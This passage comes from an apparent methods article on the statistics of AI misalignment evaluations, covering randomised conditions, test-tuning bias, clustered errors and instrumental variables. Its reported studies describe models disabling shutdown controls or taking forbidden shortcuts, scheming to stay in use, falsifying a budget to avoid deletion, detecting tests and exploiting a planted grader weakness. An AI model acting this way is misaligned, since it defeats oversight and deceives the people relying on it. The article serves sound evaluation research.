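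By contrast, whether the unsanctioned action would work made little difference. The models may have given little weight to consequences, or they may have missed the cues, which were often subtle. One cue was a calendar entry showing that two people would meet later and could exchange the suppressed information anyway. The experiment estimates the effect of adding that entry, which may be much smaller than the effect of a model believing that its action is pointless.

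The effect of goal conflict can also be interpreted in more than one way. It was especially large for the Claude 4.5 models in an environment where a user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. These models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. The evaluation scored this as unsanctioned, although it may have been reasonable. When the researchers excluded this environment and three others they considered ambiguous, the effects of goals and goal conflict shrank greatly among the more capable models. Even where the behaviour is clearly bad, UK AISI says it cannot tell whether a conflict leads models to pursue their own goals or simply makes the opportunity more noticeable.

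Evaluation awareness is another possible route. The researchers used a language model to search the transcripts for signs that a model suspected a test. Claude Opus 4.5 voiced at least some suspicion in 30% of the transcripts they checked and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 46%, though rates varied widely between environments (from 2% to 69% for Opus). Claude Sonnet 4.5 also voiced suspicion often, and earlier Claude models did so more rarely overall. In the models they analysed from other developers, the few apparent cases were ambiguous or false alarms. Goal conflict increased the odds of suspicion in the Claude 4.5 models by at most a factor of 2, and human review had an effect of similar size. For these models, assigning a conflict therefore changed both the incentives in the scenario and how much it looked like a test. The researchers considered estimating how suspicion affected behaviour, but their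 data provided no strong evidence. Even with more data, this would not have been a randomised comparison, because the researchers did not randomly assign suspicion.

### Why the capability quartiles are still a comparison between models

The researchers also examined whether more capable models respond differently to the 12 factors. They divided the models into four groups by general ability, using estimates from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks models can complete. For models that METR had not tested, they chose a group based on release date and the abilities of the same developer's other models. They found no clear trend in the overall influence of strategic factors, but some evidence that goal conflict had a larger effect on more capable models.

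That finding combines a randomised comparison with a non-randomised one. Within each quartile, random assignment identifies the effect of goal conflict, but the models were not randomly assigned to quartiles. All three Llama models are in the lowest quartile, all three Gemini models are in the second lowest, and the top half contains only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Comparing the lowest quartile with the highest therefore partly compares Meta with Anthropic and OpenAI, and older training methods with newer ones.

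An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor varies with another variable. Bansak (2017), in *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects*, explains why an interaction with a variable that was not randomised must be interpreted carefully. He imagines researchers who randomly assign towns to a training programme for civil servants and find that it works better in towns with more civil servants. This helps them predict where the programme will work, but it does not show that hiring more civil servants would make the programme work better, because those towns may differ in other ways, such as wealth.

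With goal conflict as the treatment and high capability as the second variable, the quantity that would answer the causal question is

E[{Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)} − {Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)}],

where the first number in each bracket shows whether there is a conflict and the second whether the model is highly capable. It compares the effect of conflict on the same models at two levels of capability. The quartiles compare the effect on different models.

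In an invented example, goal conflict raises harm by 4 points in every model from developer A and by 12 points in every model from developer B, whatever their capability. The low-capability group has four models from A and one from B, so its average effect is 5.6 points. The high-capability group has one model from A and four from B, so its average effect is 10.4 points. The effect of goal conflict appears 4.8 points larger in the high-capability group, although capability does not change it.

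The results for the chip-purchase email suggest that the developer matters. Within the top quartile, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send the email in 53% of runs, while GPT-5 failed in none of its 350 runs. The effect of irrelevant material was also more closely associated with developer than with capability. It increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's. The researchers are more confident in their results for individual models than in the trends.

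An interaction can also depend on the scale of measurement. If goal conflict doubles the odds of harm in two models, one model's rate of harm may rise from 2% to 4% and the other's from 20% to 33%. The models are equally sensitive on the odds scale, but the second model's increase in percentage points is nearly seven times as large.

### When evaluators tune a test until harm appears

Unsanctioned behaviour was so rare in the first versions of the institute's environments that the researchers typically saw none. They rewrote the environments until some appeared, which in some cases took around a dozen attempts. Such rewriting is common in misalignment research, but it can lead to what the paper calls circular analysis, in which the way evaluators chose a test produces the effect they later find.

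Suppose an evaluator writes 20 versions of a scenario in which an agent faces replacement, and runs each version 20 times. The true harm rate is 5% in all of them. By luck alone, the worst version will most likely show harm in 3 of its 20 runs, or 15%. The evaluator keeps that version, removes the threat of replacement and runs it again. The threat had no effect, so the rate comes out at about 5%, and the 10-point drop looks like evidence that the model was trying to preserve itself. This is regression to the mean, in which a result picked for being extreme tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

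New runs of the chosen version, with the threat included, would expose this mistake, but they would miss another version of the problem. The 20 texts may really differ, because one of them happens to combine wording and threat in a way that triggers the behaviour. An evaluator who searches with the threat in place will find such a combination, and removing the threat will break it, as might removing any other prominent paragraph. The drop is then a real effect of the threat in that text, and random assignment would confirm it, but it is weak evidence of how the model responds to threats in general.

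To reduce the problem, the researchers tested each revision on randomly chosen models and random combinations of the 12 factors, not just the combination most likely to cause trouble. They kept a revision only if it raised the average rate of unsanctioned behaviour. Some of the problem remained because their draws favoured conditions that they expected to increase this behaviour. For example, a threat of replacement was twice as likely as no threat. Revisions may therefore have suited the common conditions better than the rare ones, which would exaggerate the difference between them. The researchers think this bias is small. Even so, people rewrote the environments to produce bad behaviour, so the overall rates do not show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

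### A study of forbidden shortcuts

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) studied when agents take shortcuts such as disabling a shutdown control or moving another team's budget. It used seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, and eight variants of every task. Each of ten models attempted every variant three times, for 1,680 runs in total.

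This design tests every combination of conditions in a complete grid instead of drawing conditions at random. When the model is fixed, a grid can serve much the same purpose as randomising, because a run has no history before the evaluator sets its conditions. Running the grid in random order would still help if a provider changed its model during the experiment.

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The variants differed as follows:

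| Change | Effect on shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Official procedure blocked | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
| Rule against the shortcut made vague | +4.8 |
| Stakes described as critical | 0.0 |
| Existential framing added to critical stakes | −0.5 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | −7.6 |

Blocking the official procedure increased the number of runs in which agents took the shortcut from 4 of 210 to 37 of 210. A later review suggested that two of the 37 were scoring errors, which would reduce the effect from 15.7 to 14.8 percentage points. Giving agents permission to take the shortcut also made them take it more often, but this is not an increase in harm because the shortcut was allowed.

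The zero difference for critical stakes is weak evidence of no effect, because the experiment could easily have missed a doubling in the rate of shortcuts. There were 4 shortcuts in 210 runs at the start, so a doubling would add only about 2 percentage points, and the margin of error on the difference is about 2.6 points even if we treat the runs as independent.

The blocked procedure also shows that reading an assigned condition as a change in competence can be misleading. Models completed 98.9% of tasks when the official procedure was open and 12.0% when it was blocked, and they took more shortcuts when it was blocked. The increase in shortcuts is more simply explained by the block giving the agent a reason to take them than by less competent runs causing more harm. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues add that this variant also depends on whether the model can get around the block, so the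 15.7 points reflect both willingness and ability.

A follow-up experiment repeated the blocked variant with two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, and the models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy, a more specific rule in the prompt, and an approved way to report the problem each reduced this to 4 of 18. Because these changes were compared with new runs of the blocked variant, the drop is not just regression from unusually high earlier results. The experiment is still small, and its tasks and models were selected for their high rates of shortcuts.

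### Thousands of runs of one model

A large number of runs can make a result look more general than it is. Suppose an evaluator runs one model 10,000 times, half with a threat and half without, and harm occurs in about 20% of runs. The standard error of the threat's estimated effect on that model, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the truth, is about 0.8 percentage points. But if the true effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 6 points, the result is a much less precise estimate of the average effect across models. Its standard error for that purpose is about 6.1 points, and no number of extra runs of the same model would bring it below 6. Splitting the same 10,000 runs evenly across ten unrelated models would reduce it to about 2.1 points.

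Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the same point about test questions. In his example, where scores are right or wrong and difficulty is spread evenly, asking every question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third. More repeats can reduce it by at most two-thirds in total, because the remaining variance comes from which questions are in the test.

The usual remedy is to group related runs into clusters and calculate a clustered standard error. If s is the score of a run, s̄ the average of all n runs, and SE the ordinary standard error, then

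SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different runs in the same cluster. If runs of the same task tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points where the ordinary formula gave 0.44. To study the effect of a condition, an evaluator can apply the formula to the difference in harm with and without the condition, taken within each task and model.

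Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that whether to cluster standard errors depends on how researchers chose the cases, how they assigned the treatment, and which population they want to describe. In their simulation, the sample covered all 100 clusters, and the treatment had a positive effect in half of them and an equal negative effect in the other half. Ordinary confidence intervals for the average effect were accurate, but clustered ones were much too wide. So an evaluator who randomises each run separately and makes claims only about the tasks and models in the experiment can use ordinary standard errors. Claims about new tasks require clustering by task, and claims about new models require clustering by model.

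Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that their two Gemini models took shortcuts 14.8 percentage points more often than the other eight models. Treating all the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 11 to 19 points for this gap. They instead used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws seven tasks at random from the original seven, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap each time. This widened the interval to 5.2 to 26.6 points. When they also redrew the models within each group, it became 3.4 to 28.4 points. Redrawing the models added little width partly because the two Gemini models had almost the same rate, 17.3% and 16.7%, but two models are too few to show how a third would behave.

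In *Propensity Inference*, the number of runs per model ranged from 7,557 for GPT-5 to 60,281 for Llama 3.3 70B, so the researchers reweighted the data to make each model count equally. They also gave less weight to environments that shared a scenario, since the 11 environments came from six scenarios. They describe this weighting as "somewhat unprincipled" and suggest a better method, which would treat each model's response in an environment as one draw from a range of possible responses. Even a precise measurement in one environment would then count as a single piece of evidence about the model. They did not use this method because it would have needed many more environments than they could build.

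## How does an instrumental variable estimate the effect of capability?

An instrumental variable analysis assumes that a randomly assigned condition, such as a hint, affects harm only through run-level competence. If so, the condition's effect on harm equals its effect on competence multiplied by the effect of competence on harm. The evaluator can therefore estimate the effect of competence on harm by dividing the condition's measured effect on harm by its measured effect on competence.

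Economists have used this idea since the 1920s. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, illustrates it with an experiment on flu vaccination. Researchers randomly chose physicians to receive a letter encouraging them to vaccinate, rather than assigning patients to get the vaccine. The letter raised the share of patients who got the vaccine by 11.9 percentage points and lowered the share who went to hospital for flu-related reasons by about 1.5 points. Dividing the second change by the first gives a reduction of about 12.5 points among patients who got the vaccine because of the letter. The standard error is 9 points, so the data are also compatible with no effect. Similarly, an evaluator can't assign competence directly but can assign something that improves it.

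### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator runs one model 2,000 times on tasks that require an unfamiliar software tool. A random half of the runs include clearer documentation for the tool. Competence is whether the agent passes a checkpoint, which is to set up the tool correctly in a practice environment. Every run then moves to a live system, whether or not the agent passed, and there the agent has its first chance to do harm, such as changing another team's settings without permission. The order matters because an agent that could do harm before the checkpoint might pass or fail as a result of the harm. The invented results are:

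| Documentation | Passed | Harm among these | Failed | Harm among these | All runs with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 400 | 60 | 600 | 40 | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Clearer | 600 | 120 | 400 | 20 | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

The clearer documentation raises the pass rate from 40% to 60%, which is the first stage, and the harm rate from 10% to 14%, which is the reduced form. The estimated effect of passing on harm is

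(0.14 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20.

Passing the checkpoint raised the probability of harm by 20 percentage points in the runs that passed because of the clearer documentation. Across all runs, the documentation raised the probability of harm by only 4 points, because it changed the checkpoint result in only a fifth of them. If another improvement raised the pass rate by 10 points in similar runs, we would expect it to raise the probability of harm by about 2 points.

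A simple comparison of runs that passed with runs that failed gives a different estimate. Harm occurred in 180 of the 1,000 runs that passed and in 60 of the 1,000 that failed, a gap of 12 percentage points. Confounders such as task difficulty may distort this comparison.

The estimate of 0.20 does not show whether passing leads to more attempts at harm or only to more successful ones. To find out, the evaluator could repeat the calculation with attempted harm as the outcome.

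The standard error of the estimate is about 0.073, which is the standard error of the difference in harm (0.0145) divided by the rise in the pass rate (0.20). This treats the rise as exact, although it is also an estimate. A formula in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) allows for noise in both differences and gives 0.072. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.34. These figures treat the runs as independent, so claims about other tasks would need clustered standard errors.

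### The four assumptions

Let Z be 1 if a run gets the clearer documentation and 0 if it gets the standard version. C(z) is 1 if the run would pass the checkpoint with documentation z, and 0 if it would fail. Y(z, c) is the harm score the run would have with documentation z and checkpoint result c. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
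| Relevance | The clearer documentation changes the pass rate. | E[C(1)] ≠ E[C(0)] |
| Independence | Which runs get it is unrelated to how they would turn out. | Z ⊥ (C(0), C(1), Y(0,0), Y(0,1), Y(1,0), Y(1,1)) |
| Exclusion | It does not affect harm except by changing the checkpoint result. | Y(1, c) = Y(0, c) for every run and both values of c |
| Monotonicity | It never makes a run fail that would otherwise pass. | C(1) ≥ C(0) for every run |

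We also need to assume that one run does not affect another.

The evaluator can check relevance by comparing pass rates. Random assignment ensures independence but not exclusion, which Imbens describes as typically the most controversial assumption. In the flu experiment, a physician who received the letter might also have advised patients to avoid exposure to the virus. That would have reduced hospital visits without any vaccination, and the calculation would have included the reduction in the vaccine's estimated effect. Clearer documentation could cause a similar problem if it mentioned a command the agent could use to do harm.

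Monotonicity is plausible when the instrument makes something easier or more attractive, since few cases should respond by doing the opposite. It is less plausible when the instrument replaces one set of standards with another. Imbens and Angrist imagine two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. One accepts more people overall, but if both weigh several criteria, the stricter official will probably accept some applicants whom the more lenient one would reject. Similarly, two versions of a prompt could each help on some tasks and hinder on others.

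### Which runs the estimate describes

The four assumptions do not give the average effect of competence over all runs. To see which average they do give, divide the runs into four types by how they would respond to the documentation:

| Type of run | With standard documentation | With clearer documentation | Name in statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes | Pass | Pass | Always-taker |
| Never passes | Fail | Fail | Never-taker |
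| Passes only with help | Fail | Pass | Complier |
| Passes only without help | Pass | Fail | Defier |

Monotonicity rules out defiers, so we can work out how common the other types are. With the standard documentation, only always-takers pass, so they make up 40% of runs. With the clearer documentation, only never-takers fail, so they make up another 40%. The remaining 20% are compliers. Because assignment is random, these shares are the same in both groups, apart from chance.

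The compliers' harm rates can be found by subtraction. The 400 runs that passed with the standard documentation were all always-takers, and 60 of them ended in harm. If the exclusion restriction holds, the clearer documentation does not affect harm in always-takers, so about 60 of the 120 harmful runs that passed with it were also always-takers. The other 60 came from about 200 compliers, a harm rate of 30%. Similarly, the 400 runs that failed with the clearer documentation were all never-takers, and 20 of them ended in harm. About 20 of the 40 harmful runs that failed with the standard documentation were therefore never-takers, and the other 20 came from about 200 compliers, a harm rate of 10%. Passing raised the compliers' harm rate from 10% to 30%, which matches the 20-point effect calculated from the ratio.

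The general derivation is short. The exclusion restriction lets us write Y(c) for the harm score at checkpoint result c, whatever the documentation. Always-takers and never-takers contribute nothing to the difference in harm because their checkpoint result does not change. If p is the share of compliers and q the share of defiers, then

difference in harm = p × E[Y(1) − Y(0) for compliers] − q × E[Y(1) − Y(0) for defiers],

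difference in pass rate = p − q.

When q = 0, dividing the difference in harm by the difference in pass rate gives the average effect among compliers. Imbens and Angrist named this the local average treatment effect.

The ratio can be badly wrong when some runs are defiers. Suppose 30% of runs are compliers, where passing raises harm by 10 points, and 10% are defiers, where passing raises harm by 30 points. The instrument raises the pass rate by 20 points, but the difference in harm is 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 0. The estimated effect of competence would therefore be zero, although competence increases harm in both types. If the effect were the same in every run, defiers would weaken the instrument but would not bias the ratio.

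Some researchers doubt that an average over compliers is worth knowing. The economist Angus Deaton wrote that he found it hard to make sense of the local average treatment effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl suspected that many researchers focus on compliers because they can estimate the effect for them, rather than because they care about that group. Imbens replies with an analogy to a medical trial that enrolled only men. He argues that the researcher should report the result for men and acknowledge that it may not apply to women, rather than discard the trial. He concedes that compliers are a harder case, because nobody can identify every complier. In the example, a run that passed with the clearer documentation could be a complier or an always-taker.

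The data do limit the average effect over all runs. Always-takers have a harm rate of 15% when they pass, but nobody observes what it would be if they failed, so passing could change their rate by −85 to +15 points. Never-takers have a harm rate of 5% when they fail, so passing could change their rate by −5 to +95 points. Weighting these ranges and the compliers' 20-point effect by each group's share gives an average effect between −32 and +48 points. Imbens recommends reporting both the bounds and the compliers' effect, because the bounds alone omit the evidence of a positive effect among compliers.

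In an evaluation, compliers are the runs that the model would pass with better documentation but fail without it. Results for these runs may be a poor guide to tasks that are trivial or hopeless for the model. Another instrument, such as a longer reasoning budget, would have different compliers, so its estimate could differ and still be correct.

### When competence has many levels

Competence is often a matter of degree. Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*, showed what the ratio estimates in this case. If C can take the values 0, 1, 2 and so on up to J, and the same assumptions hold, the ratio equals

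Σ w(j) × E[Y(j) − Y(j−1) for runs with C(1) ≥ j > C(0)],

where the sum covers the levels j from 1 to J. It averages the effect of each one-level increase, among runs that the instrument moves from below level j to level j or above. The weight w(j) is the share of such runs divided by the sum of these shares over all levels. If the score is continuous, narrow steps approximate it.

Suppose the checkpoint consists of four subtasks, done in order, and an agent passes if it completes at least two. A more detailed record of the same 2,000 runs might show:

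| Subtasks completed | Standard documentation | Clearer documentation | Difference | Weight | Effect of this step on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 0.2 | 0 points |
| At least 2 | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 0.4 | 5 points |
| At least 3 | 20% | 35% | 15 points | 0.3 | 10 points |
| All 4 | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 0.1 | 30 points |

The differences add up to 50 points, so the clearer documentation raised the average number of completed subtasks by 0.5. The ratio is 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.08, or 8 points of harm per subtask. The weighted average of the last column is also 8 points. Weighting the four steps equally would give 11.25 points. The estimate is lower because the documentation rarely helped an agent complete the fourth subtask, where the effect on harm is largest.

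An evaluator can calculate the weights from the pass rates at each level, but can calculate only the overall average of the effects, not the separate effects in the last column. A run that rises by two levels counts at both steps, so the groups of runs that the weights represent can overlap.

With this more detailed record, we can see that the original estimate of 0.20 is two and a half times the effect per subtask. Treating competence as pass or fail attributes all 4 points of harm to the 20% of runs that crossed the threshold of two subtasks, although some of the harm came from runs that improved without crossing it. Angrist and Imbens proved that coding a graded treatment as pass or fail tends to overstate the average effect per level but leaves the sign correct. An evaluator should therefore record a graded score when competence has more than two meaningful levels.

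They estimated the effect of schooling on earnings. American school laws let students leave at a certain age, and those born early in the year start school older, so they can leave after less schooling. Among men born in the 1920s, those born in the last quarter of the year had 0.18 more years of schooling than those born in the first and earned about 0.9% more. The ratio of these differences suggests that an extra year of schooling raises earnings by about 5.3%. Most of the weight lies between 8 and 12 years of schooling because the laws mainly affect high-school students, so the estimate is weak evidence about the value of a university degree.

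### Two-stage least squares

Researchers usually calculate instrumental variable estimates by two-stage least squares, which consists of two regressions. In the example, they are:

1. Regress competence on the instrument. This gives a predicted pass rate of 0.40 + 0.20 × Z, which is 0.40 for runs with the standard documentation and 0.60 for runs with the clearer version.
2. Regress harm on the predicted pass rate. Harm rises from 0.10 to 0.14 as the prediction rises from 0.40 to 0.60, so the slope is 0.20.

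The prediction varies only with the random assignment, so it leaves out differences in competence that come from easier tasks or lucky seeds. With one instrument and no other variables, the slope equals the ratio. Instrumental-variable software should calculate the standard error, because the usual formula for the second regression treats the prediction as measured data.

The method can also combine several instruments. The result is a weighted average of the estimates each would give alone, with more weight on instruments that change competence more. Using many instruments can itself introduce bias.

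### How covariates can spoil the interpretation

Evaluators may want to add covariates, such as task difficulty, to both regressions. Covariates can make the estimate more precise, and they are necessary if some kinds of task were more likely than others to get the instrument. But *When is TSLS Actually LATE?* (Blandhol, Bonney and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding them can stop the estimate from being an average over compliers.

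The regressions implicitly use each run's covariates to predict its chance of getting the instrument. If this prediction is wrong for some group of runs, the estimate depends on that group's overall level of harm, including harm in always-takers and never-takers, and some of their effects enter with negative weights.

We can restate a numerical example by Blandhol and colleagues in terms of tasks. An evaluator gives the clearer documentation to 80% of runs on easy tasks, 40% on medium tasks and 80% on hard tasks, with equally many runs of each. The regressions include difficulty as a single number, −1, 0 or 1, which only allows the predicted chance to follow a straight line. The best-fitting line is flat at two-thirds, which is too low for easy and hard tasks and too high for medium ones. For the shares of compliers and always-takers in their example, and with no harm in runs that fail, the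 estimate is

(9/7) × compliers' effect − (2/7) × always-takers' effect.

If passing raised harm by 10 points in compliers and by 50 points in always-takers, the estimate would be about −1.4 points. The evaluator would conclude that competence slightly reduces harm, although it increases harm in every run that ever passes.

A separate indicator for each level of difficulty would solve the problem, because the regressions could then correctly predict the chance of getting the documentation at each level. With several covariates, an indicator for every combination of their values guarantees a correct prediction. Blandhol and colleagues surveyed 99 economics papers that used two-stage least squares with covariates, and only five used such a complete set of indicators in any analysis. They also reanalysed 13 studies, and a statistical test rejected the required condition in nine.

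Evaluators can avoid the problem more easily than economists because they control the assignment. If every run has the same chance of getting the documentation, as in the 2,000-run example, any set of covariates fixed before the assignment will predict that chance correctly.

### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if its effect on competence is small compared with the noise in measuring that effect. Suppose the clearer documentation had raised the pass rate only from 48% to 52%, and harm from 10% to 10.8%. The estimate would still be 0.20. But chance typically moves the difference in pass rates between two groups of 1,000 runs by about 2.2 points, so the measured difference could easily have been 2 points or 6 instead of 4. With the same 0.8-point rise in harm, the estimate would then have been 0.40 or 0.13. If chance had moved the difference close to zero, the estimate would have been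 very large, and if the difference had fallen below zero, the estimate would have had the wrong sign.

Weak instruments also bias estimates towards the ordinary regression, which compares runs that passed with runs that failed. Suppose we replaced the documentation with a coin toss that affects nothing, and by luck 51% of the "heads" runs passed and 49% of the "tails" runs did. The extra passes would have the usual causes, such as easier tasks. If passing runs do harm 12 percentage points more often than failing ones, we would expect 2 points more passes to come with 0.24 points more harm, so the ratio would tend towards 0.12, the same as the ordinary regression. With a weak but genuine instrument, the difference in pass rates comes partly from the instrument and partly from this kind of chance.

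The usual measure of an instrument's strength is the first-stage F statistic. With one instrument, F is the square of the ratio of the first-stage effect to its standard error. For the original documentation, F is (0.20 / 0.0219)², or about 83. For the weak version, it is about 3.

How high F should be depends on what the researcher wants to avoid. *Weak Instrumental Variables* (2021) describes the economists Stock and Yogo's definition, under which an instrument is weak if the instrumental variable estimate has more than 10% of the ordinary regression's bias. If passing raised harm by 20 points in every run and the ordinary regression gave 12, the regression's bias would be 8 points, and the instrument would be weak if the instrumental variable estimate were off by more than 0.8 points on average.

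*Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (2020) shows that, with a single instrument, the usual 95% confidence interval is guaranteed to contain the true effect at least 95% of the time only if the first-stage F is above 104.7. Many researchers stop worrying about weak instruments once F is above 10, which the paper argues is a misreading of Stock and Yogo's work. The original documentation has an F of 83, so it meets the popular threshold but not the stricter one.

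Weak instruments have produced misleading confidence intervals in influential research. Angrist and Krueger, who first used quarter of birth to study schooling, combined it with year and state of birth, which produced many weak instruments. Imbens describes how Bound, Jaeger and Baker later replaced the real birth quarters with randomly generated ones. The random quarters contained no information about schooling, so the intervals should have been very wide, but they were narrow enough to suggest a precise estimate.

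Anderson-Rubin intervals avoid the problem because they do not divide by the first stage. For each possible effect b, the evaluator subtracts b × C from the harm score of every run. If b is the true effect, this removes the part of harm that competence caused, and the average of what remains should be the same with either version of the documentation. The interval contains every b for which

(difference between the two averages)² / (standard error of that difference)² ≤ 3.84.

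For b = 0.20, the averages are 0.14 − 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.02 with the clearer documentation and 0.10 − 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.02 with the standard version, so 0.20 is in the interval. For b = 0.50, they are −0.16 and −0.10, a gap of 3.6 standard errors, so the test rejects 0.50. Testing every value gives an interval from 0.06 to 0.35, nearly the same as the usual interval, so the shortfall from 104.7 makes little difference here.

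In the weak version, the usual interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.86. If passing runs again do harm 12 points more often than failing ones, the Anderson-Rubin interval contains every possible effect, from −1 to 1. The experiment therefore gives no information about the size or direction of the effect, although the usual interval appears to rule out effects outside its range.

*One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) notes that Anderson-Rubin intervals are less precise, even when the instrument is moderately strong. It also casts doubt on whether an estimate from a single instrument can be convincingly significant if the reduced form is indistinguishable from zero. The Anderson-Rubin test of b = 0 subtracts nothing from the harm scores, so it tests whether the documentation changed harm. In the 2,000-run example, harm rose by 4 points with a standard error of 1.45, which is clear evidence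 of a change. An evaluator should run this test before dividing by the documentation's effect on capability, because the test relies only on random assignment.

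## When does an elicitation condition affect harm by a route other than capability?

Randomly assigning clearer documentation to some runs does not ensure that it affects harm only through capability. The documentation may help the agent set up the tool, but the agent may also read it as permission to change other teams' settings. If this apparent permission leads to harm, the exclusion restriction is false, and the instrumental variable estimate combines the effect of capability with the effect of the apparent permission.

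Survey researchers face the same problem with human readers. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) examine an experiment on whether people are less willing to attack a country because it is a democracy. Respondents read about a country developing nuclear weapons, described either as a democracy or as not a democracy. But people who read "a democracy" are also more likely to picture a country in Europe, which may itself affect their answers. Dafoe and colleagues show that interpreting such an experiment requires the exclusion restriction. Without it, the measured effect need not be related to the effect of believing that the country is a democracy. They found signs that researchers were aware of the problem in only 14% of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed.

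### How large the bias is

With Y(z, c) for the harm score and C(z) for the checkpoint result, as before, the documentation's total effect on harm has two parts:

E[Y(1, C(1)) − Y(0, C(0))] = E[Y(1, C(1)) − Y(1, C(0))] + E[Y(1, C(0)) − Y(0, C(0))].

The first part on the right keeps the clearer documentation in place and changes only the checkpoint result. If there are no defiers, that result changes only in compliers, so this part equals p × b, where p is the first stage and b is the average effect of passing among compliers. The other part holds the checkpoint result fixed and changes only the text. This is the direct effect, g, averaged over all runs. Dividing the total by p shows that, as the number of runs grows, the estimate converges to

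b + g/p.

In the tool-documentation example, the harm rate rose by 4 percentage points and the pass rate by 20, which gave an estimate of 0.20. Suppose that 3 of the 4 points are a direct effect, because the clearer documentation mentions a command that changes other teams' settings. Then of the 40 extra harmful runs per 1,000, 30 come from the mention of the command and 10 from passing the checkpoint. About 200 of the 1,000 runs are compliers, so passing raised their harm rate by 10/200, or 0.05, rather than the estimated 0.20.

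The error is five times as large as the direct effect because only a fifth of the runs are compliers. The direct effect can occur in any run, including those that would have passed or failed anyway, but the calculation attributes all of it to the compliers. A smaller first stage magnifies the same violation:

| Rise in pass rate | Direct effect on harm | Total rise in harm | Estimate | True effect |
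|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 3 points | 5 points | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| 20 points | 3 points | 4 points | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 10 points | 3 points | 3.5 points | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 5 points | 3 points | 3.25 points | 0.65 | 0.05 |

A larger experiment reduces the noise from a weak instrument but not this bias. With 200,000 runs instead of 2,000, the 95% interval would shrink to about 0.19 to 0.21, and the evaluator would be more confident in the wrong answer. The bias can also make the estimate too low. If the clearer documentation contained a warning that directly lowered harm by 3 points, the true effect of passing would be (4 + 3)/20 = 0.35.

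Whether an effect counts as direct depends on how the evaluator measures competence. Suppose a longer reasoning budget helps an agent both set up the tool and hide what it does afterwards. Hiding is also an ability, but the checkpoint tests only the setup, so any extra harm from better hiding is part of g. A broader measure of competence would capture more of these gains, but no measure of competence would capture a change in what the agent believes it is allowed to do.

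### What else each condition changes

The table ranks six elicitation conditions by how easy it is to defend the exclusion restriction for each, easiest first. The ranking is a judgement. A condition ranks higher if it does not change the agent's goals, permissions or available actions, and if the evaluator can confine it to the part of the run before any opportunity for harm.

| Condition | How it may raise competence | How else it may affect harm |
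|---|---|---|
| Hint about the checkpoint task | Supplies missing knowledge | Reveals a harmful option or implies permission |
| Larger reasoning budget | Allows more planning and checking | Allows more planning of harm, or more reflection on it |
| Instruction to reason step by step | Makes better use of reasoning | As for a larger budget, plus any effect of the wording |
| Expert persona | Draws out specialist knowledge | Implies authority or a different job |
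| Extra tool | Makes the task easier | Adds opportunities for harm |
| Goal instruction | Increases effort | Changes what the agent is trying to achieve |

A hint is most defensible when it is useless for doing harm. For example, it could explain an error message that appears only in the practice environment. The evaluator can also read a hint line by line and remove anything about the live system.

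Many hints would fail this check. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 400 scenarios, each with an ordinary task that the agent could complete without scheming. Some prompts added a long-term goal, such as staying in use, and hints for pursuing it. OpenAI's o1 schemed in 71% of runs with light hints and 98% with detailed hints. Runs in which a model schemed in its reasoning but not in its actions were also least common with detailed hints, at under 1% for two Qwen models and between 13% and 20% for the other three models. We would expect both results if the hints made scheming easier to carry out. But an agent may also treat a detailed plan as an instruction, and these results cannot separate the two explanations.

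A sentence can also draw attention to an option without recommending it. In one test, Gemini 3 Pro prepared a budget analysis that could lead to its own deletion, and scheming meant falsifying the figures. Telling the model that the user would review the spreadsheet later sometimes made it scheme more often. Its reasoning suggested that mentioning the review made it notice the chance to edit the spreadsheet beforehand. Ruan and colleagues found something similar when they told agents that monitors could see their actions but not their reasoning. Scheming rose by about 5 points in three models, although each increase is small enough to be due to chance.

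A larger reasoning budget adds no words to the prompt, so it cannot imply that a harmful act is permitted. But the agent may use the extra reasoning to plan such an act, or to recognise that it is harmful. These effects could cancel out in one evaluation and not in another. To limit them, the evaluator can raise the budget only before the checkpoint and give every run the same limit after it, though what the agent has already written may still influence its later behaviour.

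Telling an agent to reason step by step has the same problems and also changes the prompt. The evidence comes from *Mapping the Exploitation Surface* (Mouzouni, 2026), in which coding agents were given simple tasks, such as writing a function that sorts a list. The software that tested their code had a planted weakness that made it report a perfect score if it found a certain hidden file. Every prompt included an instruction to respect all rules and access policies, and the rest varied across 37 versions. A run counted as exploitation if one of the agent's commands or file operations contained a keyword such as "bypass", so searching for the weakness could count even if the agent never used it to cheat.

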